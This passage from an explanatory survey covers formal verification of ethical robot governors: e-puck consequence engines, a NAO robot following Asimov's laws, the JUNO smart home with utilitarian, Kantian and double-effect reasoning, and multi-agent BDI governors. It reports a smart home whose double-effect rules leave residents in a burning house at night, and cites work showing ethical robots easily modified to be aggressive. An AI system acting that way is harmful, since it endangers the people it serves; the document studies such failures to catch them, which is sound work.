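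| Outcome | E-puck trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans survive | 9% | 72% |
| Only one survives | 48% | 28% |
| Neither survives | 42% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid. Its robot reaches any square in one step, so it cannot lose time by turning back halfway through a rescue. The e-pucks that played humans drove steadily towards the hole, and the runs differed only through small variations in their starting times and directions, whereas the humans on the grid move only half the time. The simulated robot also stops once it reaches its goal, so a human who sets off late may survive only because the run has ended. The PRISM figures are exact for the grid but do not estimate how a physical robot would perform.

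The probabilities were still useful for finding a fault. In the notebook's first PRISM run, human 1 fell in with a probability of 0.125, and both humans fell in with a probability of 0.0625. The engine then scored each action by the worst outcome for any human. Losing one person therefore scored 10, the same as losing two, so the robot had no reason to save one person if it could not save both. The team changed the engine to add up the outcomes, and both probabilities dropped to zero, while the probability of human 2 falling in stayed the same.

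### Checking the engine without the robot

The grid check covers only the choices that arise on the grid. To test the engine more generally, Dennis and colleagues removed the robot and its surroundings and gave the engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. The verification environment could attach any combination of four outcomes to each action:

- the human falls into the hole
- the robot falls into the hole
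- the human is in a collision
- the robot is in a collision

Each action has 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of outcomes, so the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536, and AJPF explored them all. The engine was not a BDI agent and had no beliefs that a property could refer to, so the team made it store the predicted outcomes and the selected actions as beliefs. According to the notebook, one property took almost two hours to check.

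The main result concerns the human falling into the hole. With the brackets corrected, since the printed version has the same slip as the grid formula, it is

```
□((B(ce, sel(a₁)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₁, human(hole)))) →
     (B(ce, outcome(a₂, human(hole))) ∧
      B(ce, outcome(a₃, human(hole))) ∧
      B(ce, outcome(a₄, human(hole)))))
```

where `ce` is the consequence engine and `sel` marks a selected action. The engine selects an action that lets the human fall only if every other action would let the human fall too. The team proved similar properties for the other outcomes. For example, if the selected action sends the robot into the hole, then each alternative either does the same or leads to a fall or a collision for the human.

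These are ranking properties, and they have the same gap as the four formulas for the Ethan aircraft. Suppose the human will fall whatever the robot does, but only a₁ would also destroy the robot. The engine should reject a₁, but a faulty engine that selected it would still satisfy both properties, because every alternative also lets the human fall.

The early version of the engine, which considered only the worst outcome, would also have passed. In this environment an action either lets "the human" fall or doesn't, so no action can let two people fall, and the fault can't appear. The team found the fault only because the grid had two humans in it.

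The check is better suited to catching a wrong order of priorities. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed in three experiments how easy it is to modify an ethical robot to be competitive or even aggressive. In the rebuilt engine, swapping two entries in the precedence list would put the robot's safety before the human's. The property about human falls would then be violated, since the engine would sometimes let a person fall to spare the robot a collision. The check therefore protects people from a programmer's mistake, but not from someone who makes the change on purpose and skips the check. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing misuse requires governance backed by legislation, because engineering cannot prevent it.

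### Why a correct engine can still fail people

On the grid, human 2 falls into the hole in more than a quarter of runs, although the engine applies its priorities correctly every time. The problem starts with the robot's first move, when nobody is in danger yet. The engine therefore allows the far corner, and the robot goes there because it is close to the goal. If human 2 then approaches the hole, the robot is on the wrong side of it, and every remaining action is bad for human 2.

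The engine could not have predicted this because it simulates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues list among its limitations that it cannot tell when an action will lead to a situation with only unethical options. Checking the engine by itself cannot reveal the problem either, since each of its choices is the best one available at the time. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises consequence engines on similar grounds and proposes a supervisor that evaluates whole trajectories, keeping a running total of how far the system has strayed from acceptable behaviour.

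The engine also depends on its simulator. The e-puck version assumed that the "human", itself an e-puck, would continue in a straight line at the same speed, and corrected itself every half-second when this was wrong. Real people are harder to predict. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a robot that guesses which visible object a person intends to use or approach, and simulates the actions that would follow. A check of the engine alone would give the same result with either simulator, because the verification environment generates the predictions in the simulator's place.

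Some newer governors do not simulate outcomes. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a language model to read a description of a robot arm's task and estimate how likely the task is to be unethical. If the risk score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task. A model checker could easily verify that last step, but in the paper's tests the language model classified only about 73% of descriptions correctly and missed 419 of the 1,285 unethical ones, almost a third.

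## Checking a robot governed by Asimov's laws, and how the number of states grows

AJPF checked a rewritten version of the consequence engine that steered the e-pucks, and nothing guaranteed that the two versions behaved alike. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to narrow this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the ethical part of a robot's Python program as a BDI agent and built a tool that automatically translates such agents into a form AJPF can check. They also ran the agent on a physical robot.

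### An ethical layer that proposes its own tasks

The robot is a NAO, a small humanoid. Its ordinary controller sets goals, breaks them into tasks and turns the tasks into movements. An extra ethical layer receives the tasks the controller proposes and passes on the most ethical one. In the experiments, each task is to walk to a given place.

An ethical layer that only filters the controller's proposed tasks can help a person in danger only if one of those tasks would help. The e-puck's controller avoided this problem by proposing positions all over the arena, but Bremner and colleagues expect most real settings to have far too many possible actions for that. Their ethical layer has its own planner, which it uses only when every task from the controller would let a person come too close to danger. The planner proposes the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach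 in time, and two points further along.

A simulator predicts the outcome of each task. It assumes that the person walks in a straight line towards some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. To predict the person's destination, it extends their line of travel and picks the object closest to that line. It then calculates how close the person and the robot would each come to danger, how close the robot would get to its own destination, how far it would walk, and how long it would wait at the interception point before the person arrived.

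An earlier version of the software combined such measurements into one score, which made it hard for people to see why a task was chosen. The score also made model checking awkward, because arbitrary numbers can produce a huge or even infinite number of states. The new decision module therefore compares the measurements one by one. A log, called an ethical black box after the flight recorders in aircraft, stores the tasks considered, their measurements, the agent's beliefs, the rule applied and the result of each comparison.

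The team wrote the decision module with BDIPython, its own Python library, because roboticists commonly use Python and rarely know BDI languages. A BDIPython agent stores its beliefs in an ordinary Python data structure. Its plans, which the library calls rules, have a guard and a body but no trigger, and the agent runs the first rule whose guard holds. A guard can also pick the best item from a list, using a comparison that the programmer supplies. The guard is false if no item is better than all the others.

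### Asimov's laws as a test code

The agent's ethical principles are the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. First, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Bremner and colleagues needed an ethical code to check the robot against, and they knew of no agreed code even for simple situations. They chose Asimov's laws because these are well known, straightforward and explicitly about robots among people, whereas a general moral theory would have needed adapting. They do not recommend the laws, which have familiar faults. For example, the laws give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, the situation in which the e-puck dithered.

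The team added two rules for choosing between interceptions that are equally good under the laws. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers the place where it would wait longer, since this leaves more room for errors in the predicted timing. If the person is close to danger, it prefers the shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

### How the robot compares two tasks

Task x is preferable to task y if one of these conditions holds:

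1. x is better for the human's safety.
2. They are equal for the human's safety, and x brings the robot closer to where it has been ordered to go.
3. They are equal in both respects, and x is better for the robot's safety.
4. They are equal in all three respects, and x wins on waiting time or walking distance, whichever applies.

The order of the laws is as strict as the precedence list in the e-puck engine, but thresholds soften its effect. Suppose the threshold for human safety is 1.5 metres, and four tasks would leave the person 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 metres from the danger. The first two tasks meet the threshold, so they count as equal. Both rank above the 1.2-metre task, which ranks above the 0.8-metre task.

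Without thresholds, the second and third laws would hardly ever matter, because two tasks almost never leave a person at exactly the same distance from danger, and the first law would determine the choice even if the difference were a few millimetres. Bremner and colleagues introduced the thresholds to stop small changes in sensor readings from affecting behaviour too much, and they acknowledge that the chosen values are part of the robot's ethics. A robot with a high threshold for its own safety would be more inclined towards self-preservation.

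### Five trials in the arena

The trials took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two objects, A and B. The team designated A as dangerous and B as safe. A second NAO played the human and walked at about two centimetres a second, half the speed of the robot with the ethical layer. That robot reconsidered its choice about once a second.

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's original destination | What the robot did |
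|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, not ordered | Walked to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, ordered by the "human" | Walked to A |
| Save human | Walked towards A | B, not ordered | Intercepted the "human", then walked to B |
| Save human and obey | Walked towards A | A, ordered by the "human" | Intercepted the "human", then walked to A |
| Save human with extra rules | Walked towards A | B, not ordered | Intercepted the "human" nearer to A, then walked to B |

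The last trial shows how much the danger thresholds matter. In the "save human" trial, two of the planner's three points would have kept the "human" at a safe distance, and the robot chose the one that kept it further from danger itself. For the last trial, the team lowered both thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, because the arena was otherwise too small for the extra rules to have any effect. Both points now counted as safe for both robots, so the robot chose between them by waiting time and took the one closer to the danger. This had one advantage, as the robot reached the path of the "human" in time to stand in its way, while in the earlier rescues it had arrived from the side.

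Each result in the table comes from a single run, which Bremner and colleagues present as representative of several with the same settings. The runs were also an easy test of the simulator, because the "human" behaved just as the simulator modelled it, walking straight to an object and stopping when the robot came near. None of the trials tested the rule about shorter walks.

### The three laws as properties

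To check the decision module, the team wrote one property for each law. In the versions below, t1 and t2 are tasks, and `current(t1)` means the module has selected t1. `human_safer(t1,t2)` means t1 is safer for the human than t2, and `order_closer` and `robot_safer` compare tasks in the same way for the other two laws. Python code calculates these comparisons, and they are not among the agent's beliefs, so the properties refer to them with the percept operator P.

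```
Human safety:  □(B current(t1) → ¬P human_safer(t2,t1))

Obedience:     □((B current(t1) ∧ P order_closer(t2,t1))
                    → P human_safer(t1,t2))

Robot safety:  □((B current(t1) ∧ P robot_safer(t2,t1))
                    → (P human_safer(t1,t2) ∨ P order_closer(t1,t2)))
```

The human-safety property requires that the module never select a task if the other one is safer for the human. The obedience property requires it to select the task that follows the order more closely, unless the other is safer for the human. The robot-safety property requires it to select the task that is safer for the robot, unless the other is safer for the human or follows the order more closely.

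Together, these properties cover the whole ranking of the laws. If two tasks are equally safe for the human, the obedience property rules out selecting the one that follows the human's order less closely. If they also follow the order equally closely, the robot-safety property rules out the one more dangerous to the robot. The properties therefore avoid the gap in the formulas for the Ethan aircraft, which compared only the most serious violations. However, they don't cover waiting time or walking distance, so a module that applied those two rules the wrong way round would still pass.

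Two of the three formulas in the accepted manuscript differ from the versions above. In the manuscript, t1 ≺ t2 means that t1 is preferable, as Bremner and colleagues confirm in their supplementary material. The printed human-safety formula therefore has the tasks in the wrong order and would forbid the module from selecting the safer task. The printed robot-safety formula swaps the human's safety with the robot's. Reversing the meaning of ≺ would fix the human-safety formula but break the obedience formula, which is correct as printed. The manuscript's explanations of the formulas match the versions above, except that they describe the thresholds less precisely.

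The team almost certainly checked the right formula for human safety, because it reports a pass, and a correct module would fail the printed version as soon as it selected a task that was safer for the human. The pass for robot safety is less informative. The printed version of that formula applies only when the module has selected t1 although t2 is safer for the human, which a correct module never does, so it would pass vacuously. Dennis and Fisher described the check again in 2024 and gave the intended meaning, which is that the selected task violates the third law only if all the others violate the first or the second. Readers can check which formulas the team used in the verification files, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) have archived under the paper's title.

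### What the check covers

AJPF can run only Java, so the translation tool turns the agent's rules into Java data structures, and a Java copy of the BDIPython reasoning cycle executes them. This works only if programmers keep the rules simple. For example, the body of a rule may not contain loops or "if" statements.

The check therefore examines a model of the decision module, not the Python code that runs on the robot. The translation is automatic, which avoids the copying errors of a hand-made model, but it could still misrepresent the Python program, and BDIPython has no formal definition against which to check it. Bremner and colleagues concede that their approach has the drawbacks of both methods. It uses a program model checker, which handles large searches poorly, without the usual benefit of checking the executable code itself.

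The model excludes the simulator, the planner and the Python functions that compare distances. The verification environment supplies the comparison results instead. For each pair of tasks and each law, it returns that the first task is better, the second is better or the two are equal, and AJPF explores all three possibilities. For waiting time and walking distance, it returns only which task is better. It also varies whether the agent believes the human is close to danger.

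The thresholds are part of the functions that the environment replaces, so the check doesn't cover them. If a designer set the threshold for human safety to ten centimetres, all three properties would still pass. They would also pass if the comparison between tasks were reversed. The manuscript's formal definition does reverse it for both safety distances, so the task that leaves the human closer to danger counts as preferable. A program with this mistake would pass the check, but the robot would walk away from people who needed help. The evidence against such an error comes from the trials, in which the robot went to the "human" each time.

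The check also covers only the version of the module used when a human has given an order. When there is no order, as in three of the five trials, the robot skips the comparison for obedience, a small change that the reported results do not cover.

Bremner and colleagues believe that theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, though they note that the laboratory scenario was simple. In slides from 2023, Dennis describes the work as linking the verified version to the actual robot. The link is closer than in the e-puck study.

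### From two tasks to three

The team ran the checks on a desktop computer with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. With two tasks, each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the model became too large, and the team stopped the check after a week. The three-task check finished only when they replaced the unconstrained environment with a constrained one.

| | Two tasks, unconstrained | Three tasks, constrained |
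|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Obedience | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Robot safety | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000, even with the constraints. The search also slowed as it grew, from about 28 states a second to about 7 for the human-safety property.

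All three properties would pass vacuously for a module that never selected anything, so the team also wanted to show that the module eventually selects some task:

◇(B current(t1) ∨ B current(t2) ∨ B current(t3))

The manuscript omits the outer brackets, so that "eventually" applies only to t1, but its explanation in words matches the formula here.

In the unconstrained environment, this check quickly failed. The environment chooses the result for each pair independently, so it can report that t1 is safer for the human than t2, t2 is safer than t3, and t3 is safer than t1. Every task then loses to another, so there is no best task, the guard is false and the module selects nothing. This cannot happen with two tasks, since one of them always wins on waiting time or walking distance, if not on an earlier criterion. It cannot happen with real distances either, because if one task leaves a person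 further from danger than a second, and the second further than a third, then the first also leaves them further than the third.

For the constrained environment, the team therefore assumed that each individual comparison is transitive, meaning that if t1 beats t2 and t2 beats t3, then t1 beats t3. This alone does not rule out circular preferences. For example, t1 may be safer for the human than t3, while t2 counts as equally safe as both. If t3 also follows the order more closely than t2, and t2 more closely than t1, then t1 beats t3 on human safety, t3 beats t2 on the order, and t2 beats t1 on the order, even though each comparison is transitive on its own. To rule out such circles, the team also assumed that the overall preference between tasks is transitive and that no two tasks are each preferable to the other.

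With both assumptions in place, AJPF verified in about three days that the module always selects a task. The assumptions already guarantee that a best task exists, since one task in every pair is preferable and the preferences never form a circle. The check adds only that the translated program finds and selects that task.

Much therefore depends on the argument that the assumptions are true of the robot. The supplementary material gives informal proofs. Their main idea is that each measurement ranks the tasks, with those that are good enough tied for first place and the rest following in order of distance. Such a ranking has no cycles, and combining several of them in a fixed order of importance doesn't create any. The proofs also assume that no two tasks ever have the same distance or time. If two tasks were equal under all three laws and had the same waiting time, neither would be preferable,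 and a robot with no better option would select nothing. Bremner and colleagues left the removal of this assumption to later work.

### Why one more task makes such a difference

Computer scientists call this kind of growth state-space explosion. Each new input to a program combines with all the existing ones, so it multiplies the number of cases but barely lengthens the program's description. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011), which also uses Asimov's first law as an example of a property to check, describes the same problem for groups of agents. The time needed to check a property of their combined plans grows exponentially with the number of agents.

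In the NAO's decision module, the growth is even faster, because the environment supplies a separate set of results for every pair of tasks. With n tasks, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair has three possible results for human safety, three for the order, three for robot safety and two for whichever of waiting time and walking distance applies, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. The belief that the human is close to danger is either present or absent, which doubles the total:

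combinations = 2 × 54^(n(n − 1)/2)

Bremner and colleagues do not print this calculation, but it follows from their description of the unconstrained environment. It counts the combinations of inputs the environment could supply, not the program's states. The two numbers differ because the agent passes through several states as it processes one combination, and some combinations may share states. For two tasks, the formula gives 108 combinations, and AJPF found 1,192 states. The formula gives 314,928 combinations for three tasks and about 50 billion for four. This last increase is a factor of 157,464, so even a computer a thousand times faster would help little.

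The e-puck engine's inputs grew more slowly, since each extra action multiplied the combinations by only 16. For the NAO, a new task has to be compared with all the existing ones, so each addition multiplies the combinations by more than the one before. JPF's ability to recognise states it has already visited probably doesn't help much, because the agent stores the results of the comparisons, and different results make different states.

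### Searching impossible worlds

Most of these combinations could never occur. Take the human-safety comparison for three tasks. Three pairs with three possible results each give 27 patterns, but measured distances and a threshold can produce only ten of them:

- All three tasks are good enough, so all are equal (1 pattern).
- Two are good enough, so they are equal and both beat the remaining task (3 patterns).
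- At most one is good enough, so the tasks form a strict order from best to worst (6 patterns).

This count uses the team's assumption that no two tasks share a distance. The same ten patterns are possible for the order and for robot safety. For waiting time or walking distance, six of the eight patterns are possible, and the other two are circles. This leaves at most 10 × 10 × 10 × 6 × 2 = 12,000 combinations for three tasks, less than 4% of the 314,928. The same reasoning for other numbers of tasks gives the following totals:

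| Tasks | Pairs | Combinations in the unconstrained environment | Combinations that measurements could produce, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 3 | 314,928 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 6 | about 50 billion | about 3.3 million |
| 5 | 10 | about 420 quadrillion | about 2.1 billion |

The constrained environment removed only some of the impossible combinations. Transitivity leaves 19 of the 27 patterns for each law. One of these has t1 safer for the human than t3, with t2 equal to both. No threshold can produce this, because if t2 is good enough to tie with both, then all three are good enough and t1 and t3 are equal too. Part of the three days of computing therefore went into situations the robot could never meet.

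Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough to verify the layer, since the planner adds three whenever the controller's own tasks would put the human in danger. But in their design, the planner's tasks are added to the controller's, so the robot in the "save human" trial compared five tasks: walking to A, walking to B and walking to each of the three interception points. The result for three tasks may well carry over to five, because the module always compares tasks two at a time, but the check doesn't establish this. A direct check of the robot's decision in that trial would have to cover the case in the last row of the table.

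## Checking agents whose ethical rules depend on the situation

The NAO robot applies the same three laws in the same order everywhere. That would not suit a home that controls its own lights, because residents need light in the evening but not while they sleep. Ethan handles such differences by giving each phase of flight its own ranking, on the assumption that only one phase applies at a time. In a home, several contexts can apply at once, such as night, noisy children and a kitchen fire. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) describe JUNO, a BDI-style agent whose ethical rules change with any combination of such contexts. They used AJPF to check that one safety requirement holds whichever contexts apply.

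### HERA's models of a situation

JUNO leaves the ethical reasoning to HERA, a software library that contains several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) argues that an action is more likely to be acceptable to many people if several principles permit it. If the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask a human.

HERA needs a small causal model of the situation. The model lists the available actions, some background facts and the possible consequences, and gives a rule for when each consequence occurs. One such rule is that people can see when it is day or the lights are on. Actions and consequences can have a utility, a number that expresses how good or bad they are.

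Some principles also depend on what causes what. HERA counts x as a cause of y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To test this, it sets x to false in the model, recomputes the consequences and checks whether y still occurs.

The core of HERA, which Lindner and colleagues call a model checker, only evaluates formulas in a situation that somebody has already described. Unlike AJPF, it does not search through the runs of a program.

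### Rules that rewrite the model

A context rule in JUNO makes a set of changes to the model when its guard holds. It can replace utilities, change who benefits or suffers from something, and add goals or facts. In one of the paper's examples, the default model assigns a utility of 50 to safety, 10 to being able to see, and −1 to using electricity. The daytime rule adds the fact that people can see. The night rule reduces the utility of seeing to 0 and makes being awake slightly bad for the residents.

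In each reasoning cycle, JUNO first receives percepts and may infer further beliefs from them. It then resets to the default model and applies every context rule whose guard holds, so a context that has ended no longer affects the model. HERA receives the resulting model and returns the permissible actions. JUNO selects and executes one of them, or does nothing if there are none.

Dennis and colleagues require rules that could apply at the same time to be consistent, meaning that they must not give the same consequence different utilities. Consistent rules can still lead to bad choices together, and this is hard to notice when reading the rules one at a time. Suppose a family adds a rule for film nights that gives an uninterrupted film a utility of 60. This doesn't conflict with any rule about fires. But if a fire broke out during the film, an agent that maximised utility would not evacuate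 the house, because getting to safety has a utility of only 50.

### Two verdicts on the games console

Dennis and colleagues tested JUNO with two of HERA's principles. The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that would be true after each action and permits only the actions with the highest total.

The other comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turn this into a test that a program can apply. A person is a means if the action leads to one of its goals through something that affects that person, whether for better or worse. A person is an end if one of the goals benefits them and none harms them. (The summary in the JUNO paper omits the part about harm.) An action is permissible if

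∀p. means(p) → end(p)

so everybody who is a means must also be an end. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading of "means", which includes anybody affected by a direct consequence of the action. JUNO uses the narrower reading, which ignores people who suffer only from side effects.

The test can forbid actions that harm nobody. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The test forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is not among Bob's goals, even though everyone gains. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the test permits the gift.

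The same reasoning separates the two JUNO agents when noisy children are disturbing a parent and turning on the games console would keep them quiet. The utilitarian agent turns it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents, but the Kantian agent does so only for the presents. In both cases the children are a means, because their playing gives the parent some peace. The model records that children benefit when a parent wraps presents, which makes them an end as well, but it records no benefit to them when a parent watches television. The Kantian agent therefore leaves the console off in that case, even in the evening, when the children are allowed to play and the game is good for them.

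The verdict depends on a single entry in the model. A family who thought children benefit from a rested parent could add that effect, and the Kantian agent would then turn on the console for television too. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute their assumption.

The Kantian test can only rule out actions. On an evening when the children are quiet, every action passes, so an agent that used only this test would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian principle to choose among the actions that pass.

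*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a 2018 poster by Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the example in which three principles lead to different choices. In this version, video games are bad for the child, and the mother gets more utility from television than from wrapping presents. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, and the Kantian choice is to turn it on and remind the mother about the presents. Under double effect, the choice is to do nothing, because both other choices use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

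### Evacuating in every combination of contexts

The requirement that Dennis and colleagues checked was

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

where D(evacuate) means that the agent has attempted an evacuation. Whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it must eventually evacuate the house. AJPF proved this for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent.

The verification environment varied which guards held, both for the context rules and for the rules that produce further beliefs. AJPF explored every sequence of these changes, so it covered every combination of contexts and every order in which they could begin and end. The paper gives no state counts or running times. The case study seems to need about six yes-or-no facts (night, awake, fire, noise, television and presents), which would allow at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations at each step.

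This scenario property only requires the agent to act. An agent that ordered an evacuation every evening would also satisfy it, so designers should add a property that forbids evacuating unless the agent believes there is a fire.

The check is most useful when the rules change. Dennis and colleagues expect residents to revise their rules, for example when they change their minds about screen time. Trial and error may be enough for screen-time rules, but not for fire safety. If a family added the film-night rule and somebody repeated the check, AJPF would return a run in which a fire breaks out during a film. The MCAPL distribution includes JUNO and a new implementation of HERA, so others can run such checks, although Dennis's 2024 manual does not explain how to use either.

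### A home that does not evacuate at night

JUNO can also use double effect, a principle with roots in Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving something good, even where it would forbid causing the same harm as a means. The smart home that failed to evacuate at night in Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper was a JUNO agent that used this principle. Dennis had outlined the case in the 2021 talk on explicitly ethical agents.

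The published model, lightly tidied, contains these rules and utilities:

```
lights_on           :=  turn_lights_on
people_can_see      :=  lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house  :=  evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe     :=  people_leave_house or not danger_in_house

utility(lights_on)        =  -1
utility(people_are_safe)  =  10
```

The −1 stands for the resources that the lights consume. Everything else has no stated utility and presumably counts as 0. The model also gives each action an intended consequence. For an evacuation attempt, it is that people leave the house, and for turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on. The printed rules omit the fact that a fire makes the house dangerous, but Dennis's slides include it.

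The agent can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. At night, people get out only if it does both. The table applies the five conditions of double effect to that option:

| Condition | In the published model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Neither action has a negative utility | Holds |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | One intended consequence, the lights being on, is worth −1 | Fails |
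| 3. Some intended consequence is good | The intended consequences are worth −1 and 0 | Fails |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | People would not be safe (10) without the lights being on (−1) | Fails |
| 5. The consequences are good overall | 10 − 1 = 9 | Holds |

Dennis and Fisher name only condition 4 as the cause. Conditions 2 and 3 also fail, because the model lists the lights being on as an aim in itself and doesn't list the residents' safety as an aim. As printed, condition 3 would forbid an evacuation even in daylight. The published model is a simplified version of the one the team developed, so these extra failures may not have occurred in the program itself. They are also easy to correct. If the intended consequences were that people can see and that they are safe, conditions 2 and 3 would hold and the home would evacuate by day, but at night it would still fail condition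 4.

Dennis and Fisher's formulas for conditions 2 and 4 are slightly stricter than their explanations in words, but this doesn't affect any result in the table.

None of the other options is permissible at night either. Attempting an evacuation in the dark gets nobody out, so its total utility is 0. Turning on the lights alone totals −1, and doing neither totals 0. All three fail condition 5, which requires a positive total. JUNO then falls back on doing nothing, even though double effect does not permit it. Dennis and colleagues point out that every action JUNO executes has passed HERA's test, but the fallback is an exception. Here it leaves people in a burning house, so the home, like the aircraft with failed brakes, has no harmless default.

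The other two principles permit the evacuation. For the utilitarian agent, turning on the lights and evacuating is worth 9, more than any alternative. The Kantian test permits it because the residents benefit from the goal. Lindner and Bentzen pointed out this difference in 2018 with the example of a man who must amputate his own leg to survive. Their Kantian test permits the amputation, but double effect, strictly applied, never permits a bad means.

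### Why approval by stakeholders is not enough

The argument for relying on stakeholders' approval is that a top-down system states its values and priorities explicitly, so if the people affected approve them and the decision procedure follows them, the system is correct by construction and needs no further check. Dennis summed up the challenge as "So what is there to prove?" in slides from 2023.

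Residents asked to approve the smart home would see four common-sense rules, along with a small negative value for using the lights and a large positive value for being safe. None of these looks wrong on its own. The problem appears only when condition 4 is applied to a chain of causes in which the lights lead to seeing, seeing to leaving, and leaving to safety. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood the conditions themselves, and they think many people would have missed the problem, especially those not trained to work out the consequences of formal rules. Translating the model into plain language would probably not help much, since each rule is already easy to understand.

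Somebody has to work out what the home would do in every combination of contexts, which is what the model checker is for. This is true even if, as a defender of stakeholder approval could reply, the residents should have been shown that behaviour instead of the rules behind it. Dennis and Fisher add that designers cannot always consult people so thoroughly, for instance if a system adapts to its users' values after installation.

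People still have to judge that staying put in a fire is wrong, and a single small model cannot show how often approved rules go wrong in practice. Dennis and Fisher do not say whether a model check or an ordinary run first revealed the problem. Checking the fire property would reveal it, because the combinations AJPF explores include a fire at night.

### Moving the cost of the lights

The designers of JUNO could not agree on how to correct the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on:

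```
electricity_consumed  :=  lights_on

utility(lights_on)             =   0
utility(electricity_consumed)  =  -1
```

If HERA switches off `electricity_consumed` in this model and leaves the lights on, people still get out. The electricity use is now a side effect instead of a means, so condition 4 holds. Condition 2 holds too, but condition 3 still fails unless the designers also list safety as an intended consequence. One example in the 2021 paper already attaches the −1 to the electricity instead of the lights.

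The new model's account of cause and effect is questionable. A lamp shines because it draws current, so a more accurate model would put the use of electricity before the light, which would make using electricity a means again. Dennis and Fisher could answer that the current itself is harmless and that the real harm is the bill or the emissions that follow. Cases like this raise what philosophers call the closeness problem, which they have long debated. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, an essay on intention and evaluation, describes it as the difficulty of properly separating closely related parts of an action.

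More seriously, the same change could excuse actions that the principle is supposed to forbid. In an example by Lindner and colleagues, a care robot motivates the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a utility of −1, and the health he gains from exercising has a utility of 5. Condition 4 forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. The chain of causes has the same form as the one in the smart home example. If a designer gave the false belief a utility of 0 and moved the −1 to a further consequence, "Mr Smith has been wronged", the principle would permit the lie. Whether condition 4 applies would then depend on how the designer divided up the events.

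The designers could instead add a rule that removes the cost of the lights during a fire, as JUNO already does with the small cost of leaving the house. This would be simple, but it would solve only the problem with fires. In Dennis's slides, being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. On an ordinary evening, getting that benefit would still mean accepting a cost of 1, so condition 4 would keep the lights off.

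Alternatively, the designers could limit condition 4 to harms above a threshold. This would be closer to the original doctrine, which philosophers usually apply to serious harms such as a death. But the lie to Mr Smith also has a utility of −1, so any threshold that allowed the lights would allow the lie too, unless the designers gave deception a lower utility. After any of these repairs, repeating the fire check would show whether the home now evacuates in every context, but not whether the repaired principle is still a sensible version of double effect.

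### Governors that combine several agents

HERA works from a single model into which someone has already entered all the causes and values. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed an arbiter design in which separate programs assess different ethical concerns. They argued that this would make it possible to verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Rafael Cardoso, Angelo Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher built a general-purpose version of this design in the BDI language Jason. They presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published it as *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022).

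Their governor consists of several BDI agents. An execution agent requests advice whenever an action needs ethical reasoning. Evidential reasoners, each of which covers one concern such as safety or privacy, reply with a suggested action and a recommendation. An arbiter compares the replies and sends its choice back to the execution agent. The code for this exchange is the same in every application, so a programmer needs to write only the parts specific to each one.

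In the first of two case studies, a simulated robot accompanies a person who walks around a grid with patches of radiation. The safety agent recommends staying close and giving warnings, while the autonomy agent recommends keeping a distance, particularly once the person is annoyed. Each agent assigns a utility to its suggestion. The arbiter multiplies each utility by a weight that the designers choose, then picks the suggestion with the highest result. In runs of 200 steps, giving more weight to autonomy increased the person's exposure to radiation. Giving more weight to safety annoyed the person more often without reducing exposure, because the warnings already had high utilities.

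The second case study replaces the numbers with "yes", "no" and "maybe". A smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. The privacy, safety and legal agents can suggest warning the teenager, the parents and the authorities, respectively, and the reliability agent can suggest recording the event. The arbiter passes on every suggestion marked "yes". If there are none, it takes the "maybe" suggestion from the agent with the highest priority. In the sample run, only the privacy agent's suggestion was marked "yes", so the home warned the teenager, although the safety agent had the highest priority.

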